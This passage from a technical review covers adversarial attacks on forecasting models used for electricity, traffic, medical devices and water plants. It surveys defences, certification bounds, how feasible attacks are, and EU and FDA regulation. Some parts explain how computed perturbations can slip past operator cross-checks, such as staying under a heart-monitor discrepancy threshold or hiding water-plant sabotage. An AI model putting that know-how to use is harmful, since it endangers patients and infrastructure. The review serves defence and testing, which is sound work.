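$$\big|P(g_\sigma(x) \le r) - P(g_\sigma(x+\delta) \le r)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|,$$

where d is the number of series and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In words, the attack can change the forecast probability of staying below any given level only by a limited amount.

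The limit is too loose to be useful here. Suppose all readings are close to 1, σ is 0.1, and an attacker changes each of one customer's 96 readings by 1%. Then ‖δ‖ is 0.098 and the limit is 3.1, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The overlap of two normal distributions gives a much tighter limit, $2\Phi(\|\delta\|/2\sigma) - 1$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example the tighter limit is 0.38, so the attack could at most turn a 31% risk of high demand into a 69% risk. For changes of 50%, even this limit is almost exactly 1.

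The guarantee doesn't limit how far the average forecast can move, because a small probability of an enormous value can shift an average a long way. It also assumes equal noise on every reading, but the noise in the experiments was proportional to the reading, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the forecasters that Liu and colleagues tested.

The third defence is a form of adversarial training in which a second network generates the attacks. The two networks train alternately. The attacking network learns changes that raise the forecaster's error, and the forecaster learns to predict correctly despite them. The table gives the loss under the first version of the attack.

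| Defence | Electricity, no attack | 1 series | 5 series | All others | Traffic, no attack | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.577 | 0.828 | 0.228 | 0.464 |
| Noisy training | 0.229 | 0.295 | 0.555 | 0.841 | 0.157 | 0.406 |
| Noisy training and smoothing | 0.218 | 0.283 | 0.556 | 0.833 | 0.153 | 0.424 |
| Attacking network | 0.215 | 0.299 | 0.527 | 0.750 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

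Smoothing made almost no difference once the model had trained on noisy data. Both methods improved ordinary forecasts, but neither helped on the electricity data when the attacker controlled all the other series. After the model trained against an attacking network, the full attack raised its loss on the traffic data by only 7%.

On the electricity data, when the attack altered all the other series, the defense lowered the quantile loss from 0.828 to 0.750 but raised the average percentage error from 101% to 125%. The results varied so much between forecasts (by about ±0.4 in the loss) that neither difference is good evidence that the defense helps or hurts.

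Liu and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the attack for each defended model, so even the traffic result may be too optimistic.

### Attacking the defence as well

A real attacker can study a defence before choosing the changes. Athalye and colleagues showed how much this matters when they broke most of the image defences they examined. A fair test of a defended forecaster would do at least the following:

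1. Compute the changes on the defended model, using its own weights.
2. Include the whole defence in the calculation. For smoothing, this means averaging the gradient over many noisy copies.
3. Add steps and random restarts until the error stops growing.
4. Try attacks that don't use the gradient, in case saturated gates have made it useless.
5. Raise ε until the forecasts become worthless. If they never do, the attack isn't working.

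*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* describes defence as a game in which the forecaster's designer moves first and the attacker responds. Its training procedure computes new attacks on the current model in every round. A detector's alarm threshold, rather than ε, limits the attacker.

The gains were much smaller than in the studies that used old examples. On three public data sets, training reduced the average error under attack by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for daily births. The river flow gain came from better forecasts on clean data, where the error fell from 10.62 to 7.35. The retrained model was slightly more vulnerable to the attack, which added 2.75 to its error, compared with 1.44 for the original model.

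### Bounding every possible output

However carefully researchers attack a model, someone else may find a better attack. Certification avoids this problem by calculating limits L and U that contain the model's output for every permitted input. With correct answer y and tolerable error τ, a forecast is safe if

$$y - \tau \le L \quad\text{and}\quad U \le y + \tau.$$

An airline that services engines with fewer than 20 flights left only has to know that L and U lie on the same side of 20.

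The exact limits for an LSTM take too much computation to find, so verifiers calculate wider ones. A certificate based on these wider limits is still valid, but a failure to certify doesn't show that the predictor is vulnerable, because the limits may be too wide.

Products between gates are a major cause of loose bounds. Suppose a reading x can vary by 0.2 either way, an input gate equals 0.5 + x and the candidate content equals 0.5 − x. Their product is 0.25 − x², which stays between 0.21 and 0.25. A verifier that bounds the two factors separately gets a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for each, and therefore 0.09 to 0.49 for their product. That range is ten times as wide as the true one, because the method doesn't account for the content shrinking as the gate opens.

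Better verifiers keep track of such links with linear formulas. The product of a gate and its content forms a curved surface, which the verifier encloses between two planes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, trace how the planes improved. POPQORN introduced linear bounds for recurrent networks in 2019. Cert-RNN (2021) fitted them more closely to the S-shaped functions and treated different cases of the product separately. Prover, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds each plane by minimising its average distance from the surface. Lin and colleagues' own verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the two planes together to make the space between them small and compact.

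They tested it on LSTMs that read each image of a handwritten digit in a few strips. The table shows the percentage of images certified when no pixel changes by more than 0.012.

| Time steps | Units | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism's share of certified images fell by 30 percentage points when the series went from four steps to seven. If the strips divide one image between them, the longer series gives the attacker no more pixels to change, so the loss comes from the extra steps. Splitting each surface into 16 pieces helps. For the two-layer network, it certified 96% of images at a limit of 0.014 and 64% at 0.020. But it takes about 38 seconds per image, ten times as long as the simple version.

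### Why long windows are so difficult

The verifier's error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a small example of how badly this can go. Their system has a two-number state that rotates and shrinks at each step:

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad |x_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

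Old changes fade, since each step multiplies the length of the state by 0.85, and the state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. A simple verifier stores the possible states as an upright box. Each rotation tilts the box, so the verifier has to replace it with a larger upright box that contains it. This enlargement is greater than the shrinking, and after $t$ steps the box's half-width is $2.5\,\varepsilon(1.2^t - 1)$. That is 6.5ε after 7 steps and almost 16,000ε after 48 steps, the length of the hospital window.

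Xie and Alanwar also construct a two-unit LSTM in which changes fade in the same way, but the box for its hidden state eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide, however small ε is. The hidden state can only range from −1 to 1, so the box excludes at most 53% of that range. In the LSTMs and GRUs they trained, the boxes reached their full width after a few dozen steps.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, try to recover lost precision when a unit's input could be positive or negative by handling the two cases separately, with tighter limits in each. In their example, certification fails at first because the correct class has a score of at least 0.18 while a rival's could be as high as 0.21. After one split, the correct class scores at least 0.23 against at most 0.19 for the rival in one case, and at least 0.27 against at most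 0.17 in the other, so both cases pass.

Each split can double the work, so the method splits only the units that influence the output most. On LSTMs with 32 units, it certified 23 of the 34 digits that the basic method failed to certify at two time steps, but only 8 of 50 at seven. It certified these digits at the first value of ε where the basic method had failed, and the values tested were only 0.001 apart.

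The certified perturbation sizes overlap with one of the attacks on engine models, since Basak and colleagues needed a limit of only 0.01. The certified windows of seven steps are close in length to the insulin monitor's six, but much shorter than the 80 cycles that the engine models read. None of these three studies certifies a sensor forecaster, so it is unknown whether the insulin monitor could be certified in practice.

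Simpler recurrences make the task easier. In minGRU, a stripped-down GRU, the gates depend only on the input and not on the hidden state:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1.$$

Each entry of the state keeps a fraction of its old value and never mixes with the others, so the update doesn't rotate the state. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes therefore lose no precision from one step to the next, although they can lose a lot within a step, when the verifier calculates the ranges of a and u. When the inputs repeat, they can certify a prediction for any number of repetitions with a fixed amount of computation.

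They trained small minGRU-type text classifiers with these limits as part of the training goal. The classifiers stayed above 80% accuracy. Almost as many of their predictions could be certified with the added text repeated any number of times as with no added text. The same training pushed Mamba, a better-known model with a similar recurrence, below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

### Would a different architecture help?

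A model can be easier to certify without being robust, and many forecasters have already replaced the LSTM with other models. Liu and colleagues repeated their traffic attack on Informer, a transformer. Altering all the other series raised its mean squared error from 0.055 to 1.31, nearly a fivefold rise in RMSE. Training against an attacking network, which had worked well for DeepVAR on the same data, raised Informer's error further, to 2.18.

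In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked DLinear, which is little more than a weighted sum of past values, and another transformer, PatchTST. The method adjusts the input to bring the forecast close to a false one chosen by the attacker, while keeping the changes small. It measures both the forecast's distance from that target and the size of the input changes, first on the series themselves and then on their frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves, which makes it easier to penalise changes that disturb a daily cycle or add an unnatural jitter. No reading could move by more than 0.25 on normalised data.

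On electricity data, the attack cut the average distance between forecast and target from 0.247 to 0.154 for PatchTST and from 0.255 to 0.151 for DLinear. PGD cut it to 0.185 for PatchTST and 0.175 for DLinear. DLinear, a linear model, was thus about as easy to steer as PatchTST, a transformer.

But the target was only 10% above the true future values, which is less than 0.1 for a typical value on normalised data, so most of the initial distance to the target must have been ordinary forecasting error. Moving the forecasts towards the target may have made them more accurate, but Feng and colleagues don't report the distance to the true values. The experiment shows that someone who controls the inputs can steer these models, but the attacker must also know the true future values, and the experiment doesn't measure harm.

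Spacetime, the state space forecaster in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, is easier to analyse because its recurrence is linear. If its nonlinear layers are ignored, the forecast is a matrix H times the past readings, and the worst attack of a given overall size can be computed directly from H. The entries of H contain powers of the matrices that update the state at each step. By the end of the model's 84-hour window, a change made at the start is about 60 times larger if the state grows by 5% a step, but only about 1% of its original size if the state shrinks by 5% a step. Training doesn't rule out growth. In an LSTM, the direct memory route can't amplify a change because the forget gate can't exceed 1.

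In an experiment with a simplified model, error under attack grew with both the window length and the forecast horizon. But in the test of longer windows, the part of the model that reads the input was stable, with factors between 0.87 and 0.93, so growth in that part can't explain why the error rose with window length.

The study's most effective attack multiplies every past reading by the same factor, chosen without using the model so that the forecast error stays just below the alarm threshold. On the births data, this scaling raised the average error from 379.1 to 922.4, while PGD, a gradient attack, raised it only to 379.5. PGD had failed to find the worst change, which also casts doubt on the robustness figures that rely on it.

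For the electricity customer in the study, whose load averaged very roughly 740 kW, the threshold would let the attacker scale the readings by about 16%. Any forecaster that predicts tomorrow's demand from today's, whether an LSTM, a transformer or a linear model, would then be wrong by about the same percentage.

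## Access, evidence of real attacks and regulation

Every attack on a recurrent predictor requires a way to change the predictor's input data. An attacker who scales a customer's electricity readings by 16% needs only this write access, not gradients. Most attacks also depend on knowledge of the model, on timing, and on getting past range checks and human review. The published attacks make very different assumptions about these conditions.

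| Target | Data to alter | Knowledge of the model | Practical obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity demand | 14 hours of meter readings | Weights, or the same training data | Each reading has one stored value, and voltage, current and power must agree |
| National electricity demand | Temperature forecasts | A substitute model, or many queries | The operator can compare another weather service |
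| Aircraft engine life | Up to 80 flights of sensor readings | Weights, or a network trained on the same data | A device must stay hidden on the aircraft's data bus |
| Death in intensive care | About 27 entries in one record | Weights | Doctors read and act on the same entries |
| Blood glucose | Readings sent over Bluetooth | The model's error on trial readings | Finger-prick tests, and limits on how fast glucose can rise |
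| Water treatment | Three or four data streams on average | Weights, thresholds and the plant's future behaviour | Sensor noise can set off an alarm |
| Network intrusion | Length and timing of the attacker's own packets | Weights | The connection must work and the attack must still do harm |

Attackers can get write access most easily to network traffic, because they send the packets, and to unauthenticated aircraft broadcasts. In the other cases, they have to break into a device, a link or a database.

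Read access to one device can help an attacker falsify data on another. Elnawawy and colleagues describe a patient whose glucose meter lets an attacker alter readings and whose phone lets the attacker only read data. The phone holds the patient's meal times and insulin doses, which help the attacker choose believable readings. For example, a false rise in glucose looks normal just after a recorded meal but might not at three in the morning. Assessing each device separately can therefore understate the risk from the phone.

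An attacker may also get in through equipment that is not usually considered part of the model. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known flaw in the camera that supplies images to IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, but the camera comes with a Windows 7 computer, which does have known flaws.

Real attackers would probably find it harder to learn about the model than the experiments suggest. Most experiments gave the attacker the model's weights or the victim's training data, and a company that sells a predictor normally publishes neither. In a live attack, the attacker must also choose changes before later readings exist.

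### When a small change beats a crude one

Someone with write access can often just send false data. Let D be the largest change that the checks on the data let through, a the smallest computed change that achieves the attacker's goal, and c the smallest simple change that achieves it, such as adding the same amount to every reading. Computing the change helps only if

$$a \le D < c.$$

The heart-rate monitor in the earlier example forecasts 85.6 beats per minute and sounds an alarm above 90. Adding the same amount to all five readings triggers the alarm once that amount exceeds 4.4 beats. Raising or lowering each reading according to the sign of its weight triggers it with changes of only about 1.5 beats. If staff compare the readings with a second monitor and investigate differences of more than 3 beats, only the sign-based attack goes undetected. If they tolerate differences of 5 beats,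 adding a constant works too, and if they tolerate only 1, both attacks fail.

A check on the jumps between readings could catch the computed attack more easily than a constant offset. The computed change moves neighbouring readings in opposite directions, which doubles the largest jump in the window from 3 beats to 6. A constant offset causes one jump when it begins and leaves later jumps unchanged.

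Few of the experiments measured c. Those on engine models and Swiss electricity demand did not compare their attacks with a constant offset. But the Spacetime tests included a simple change, and it beat PGD.

A computed change has a clear advantage over simple replacement in network traffic, because an attacker who replaces the packets with harmless ones can't carry out the attack. It could also help deceive a patient who checks a glucose sensor with a finger-prick test. If the test shows 100 mg/dL, the patient will reject a false sensor reading of 180 but will probably accept one of 108, since sensors often differ from blood tests by that much.

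In a water plant, an attacker with a copy of the LSTM could hide sabotage by falsifying far fewer data streams than replaying old data required. The advantage came from choosing the right streams and values, not from keeping the changes small.

An attacker gains little from computing an adversarial perturbation when a simple falsification already looks plausible, such as a false potassium result or a slow drift in a few engine sensors' readings.

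### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have falsified sensor data in the real world without needing adversarial examples. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to the monitoring systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it sabotaged the centrifuges. Since 2023, false satellite navigation signals near several war zones have made airliners calculate and broadcast wrong positions.

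The evidence from medicine consists mostly of ransomware, security flaws and demonstrations by researchers. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US FDA's current guidance, mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Both disabled equipment or services. Niu and Lam cite early experiments in which researchers showed that they could order a pump to deliver lethal insulin doses over unencrypted wireless links from at least 20 metres away, without needing to fool a glucose forecaster.

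Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system when they published in 2024. They mention reported breaches of pacemakers, but the headline of the news article they cite describes a recall of 500,000 devices over a hacking risk rather than an actual breach.

Outside research, there is no widely known case of anyone using an adversarial example against a working LSTM or other recurrent predictor of sensor or clinical data. The closest case is that of the Korean satellite, whose anomaly detector went offline after its developers reproduced a published attack on it. The absence of known cases is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack could look like sensor noise followed by a bad forecast. An operator who stores only the readings that reached the model also has no originals to compare them with.

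### Twenty medical devices

Recurrent networks appear in products on the market. By late 2022 the FDA had approved 521 devices that use machine learning. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of them, from 13 of the FDA's 15 medical specialties, and listed recurrent networks for three of the 20.

| Device | Purpose | Network listed | Known flaws in compatible equipment | Security guideline listed |
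|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing by camera | Convolutional LSTM | Yes, in infrared-sensitive cameras | FDA guidance |
| d-Nav | Predicts insulin doses | Feed-forward network and LSTM | None found | FDA guidance |
| BrainScope TBI | Assesses brain injuries | CNN and recurrent network | Uses no third-party sensors | None |

Oxehealth's network reads video, so only the other two handle anything like the tables of measurements in most attack studies.

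The researchers took each device's type of algorithm from the summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA or from their websites. When neither gave it, they guessed from the device's task and inputs. They marked six of the 20 algorithms as guesses, none of them for the three devices above. Some unmarked entries also look doubtful. For example, the survey lists Darknet-53, an image-recognition network, for WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes app that processes numbers. The attack it cites for the app comes from a paper on diagnosing eye disease.

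For d-Nav, the survey cites Zhou and colleagues' attack on simulated insulin monitors. That attack shows that a related kind of network can fail, but neither study tested an attack on d-Nav. Elnawawy and colleagues themselves warn that a published attack on a type of algorithm doesn't prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

The researchers found that over 80% of the manufacturers either disclosed no security risk assessment or used an inadequate one. Another 5% used proprietary methods, and 12% used existing techniques that the researchers also consider insufficient. These percentages can't all be shares of 20 devices, because 12% of 20 isn't a whole number. They roughly fit 14, 1 and 2 out of 17, perhaps because the researchers left some devices out of the count.

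The "over 80%" figure partly reflects the researchers' judgement of what is adequate. A firmer figure comes from their list of devices, which shows no security guideline for 11 of the 20. But that count is based only on public documents, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA an assessment that its public summary omits. The approvals also came before March 2023, when US law began to require cybersecurity information in applications for internet-capable devices.

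### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The fourth paragraph covers errors and faults. The fifth covers attacks and requires technical measures to address, "where appropriate", inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

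A test with random noise is therefore relevant mainly to the fourth paragraph and is weak evidence of compliance with the fifth. The article sets no perturbation limit, test method or pass mark, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that legal terms need to match those of machine learning research more closely.

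None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water and electricity. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

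Many of the predictors in the attack studies may never come under Article 15:

- **Forecasts used for efficiency.** A safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce danger, or must endanger people or property if it fails. A demand forecast that only saves an electricity supplier money would probably not qualify.
- **Aviation and machinery.** These are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Regulators are to build similar requirements into the rules for each sector.
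- **Systems already on sale.** If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Products with equivalent rules.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties, including those in Article 15, because other product laws protect people at least as well.

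According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), a Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B as well, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery but still treats medical devices as part of Section A.

### FDA guidance and the NIST taxonomy

The FDA issued its current guidance on 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is. Section 524B covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers of these devices must have a plan for handling security flaws found after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components.

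The FDA guidance recommends assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can "alter, drop, and replay packets". A manufacturer that follows this advice can't dismiss false sensor readings by arguing that nobody could get into the network. For links such as Bluetooth, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider extra protection in case the standard protocol has a flaw. Authenticating each reading would stop both crude falsification and adversarial examples on that link, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the sensor.

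The FDA's list of security tests includes malformed and unexpected inputs, fuzz testing (which feeds a program many unusual inputs) and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It does not mention adversarial examples. Fuzz testing would be a poor substitute, because an adversarial window is well formed and random changes rarely align with the gradient. A penetration tester could try a gradient attack, but only if the manufacturer included the model in the test's scope.

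A separate FDA draft from January 2025 on devices that use AI does list model evasion as a threat. The FDA's agenda puts the final version on the B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list.

Niu and Lam point out that in both the US and the EU, manufacturers decide how thoroughly to analyse threats, subject to the regulator's review. They add that current guidelines provide no formal way to independently assess how well a product can withstand an attack.

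NIST, the US standards agency, describes its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy covers evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, as well as poisoning of training data and attacks on privacy. It gives developers and regulators shared terms for what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a manufacturer that reports a "black-box" test should make clear whether the tester had the training data.

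### What a developer would test and document

None of these texts tells a developer how to test an LSTM. Given what they require and the gaps in the published experiments, a convincing file on a recurrent predictor would include:

1. **The data path.** A map of every point between the sensor and the model where someone could read or alter data, including the software that fills in missing values, with the number of sensors and time steps exposed at each point.
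2. **Limits in real units.** The largest change tested for each variable, in degrees, volts or mg/dL, with reasons why the correct answer should stay the same.
3. **Simple comparisons.** Results for random noise, constant offsets and replayed data under the same limits and checks, so that a reviewer can see what computing the change adds.
4. **Computed attacks.** Attacks on the complete system, including its detectors and defences, with one value per reading across overlapping windows.
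5. **Consequences.** The number of missed alarms, late repairs or dangerous doses, as well as the change in average error.
6. **Versions and dates.** The exact model, data and settings tested, and a rule for repeating the tests after retraining. The FDA recommends security tests at regular intervals after release, for example every year.
7. **Evidence after an incident.** The FDA suggests that manufacturers describe how a device captures forensic evidence. For a predictor, this should include a protected copy of the readings made at the sensor, because a log of what the model received would contain only the altered values.
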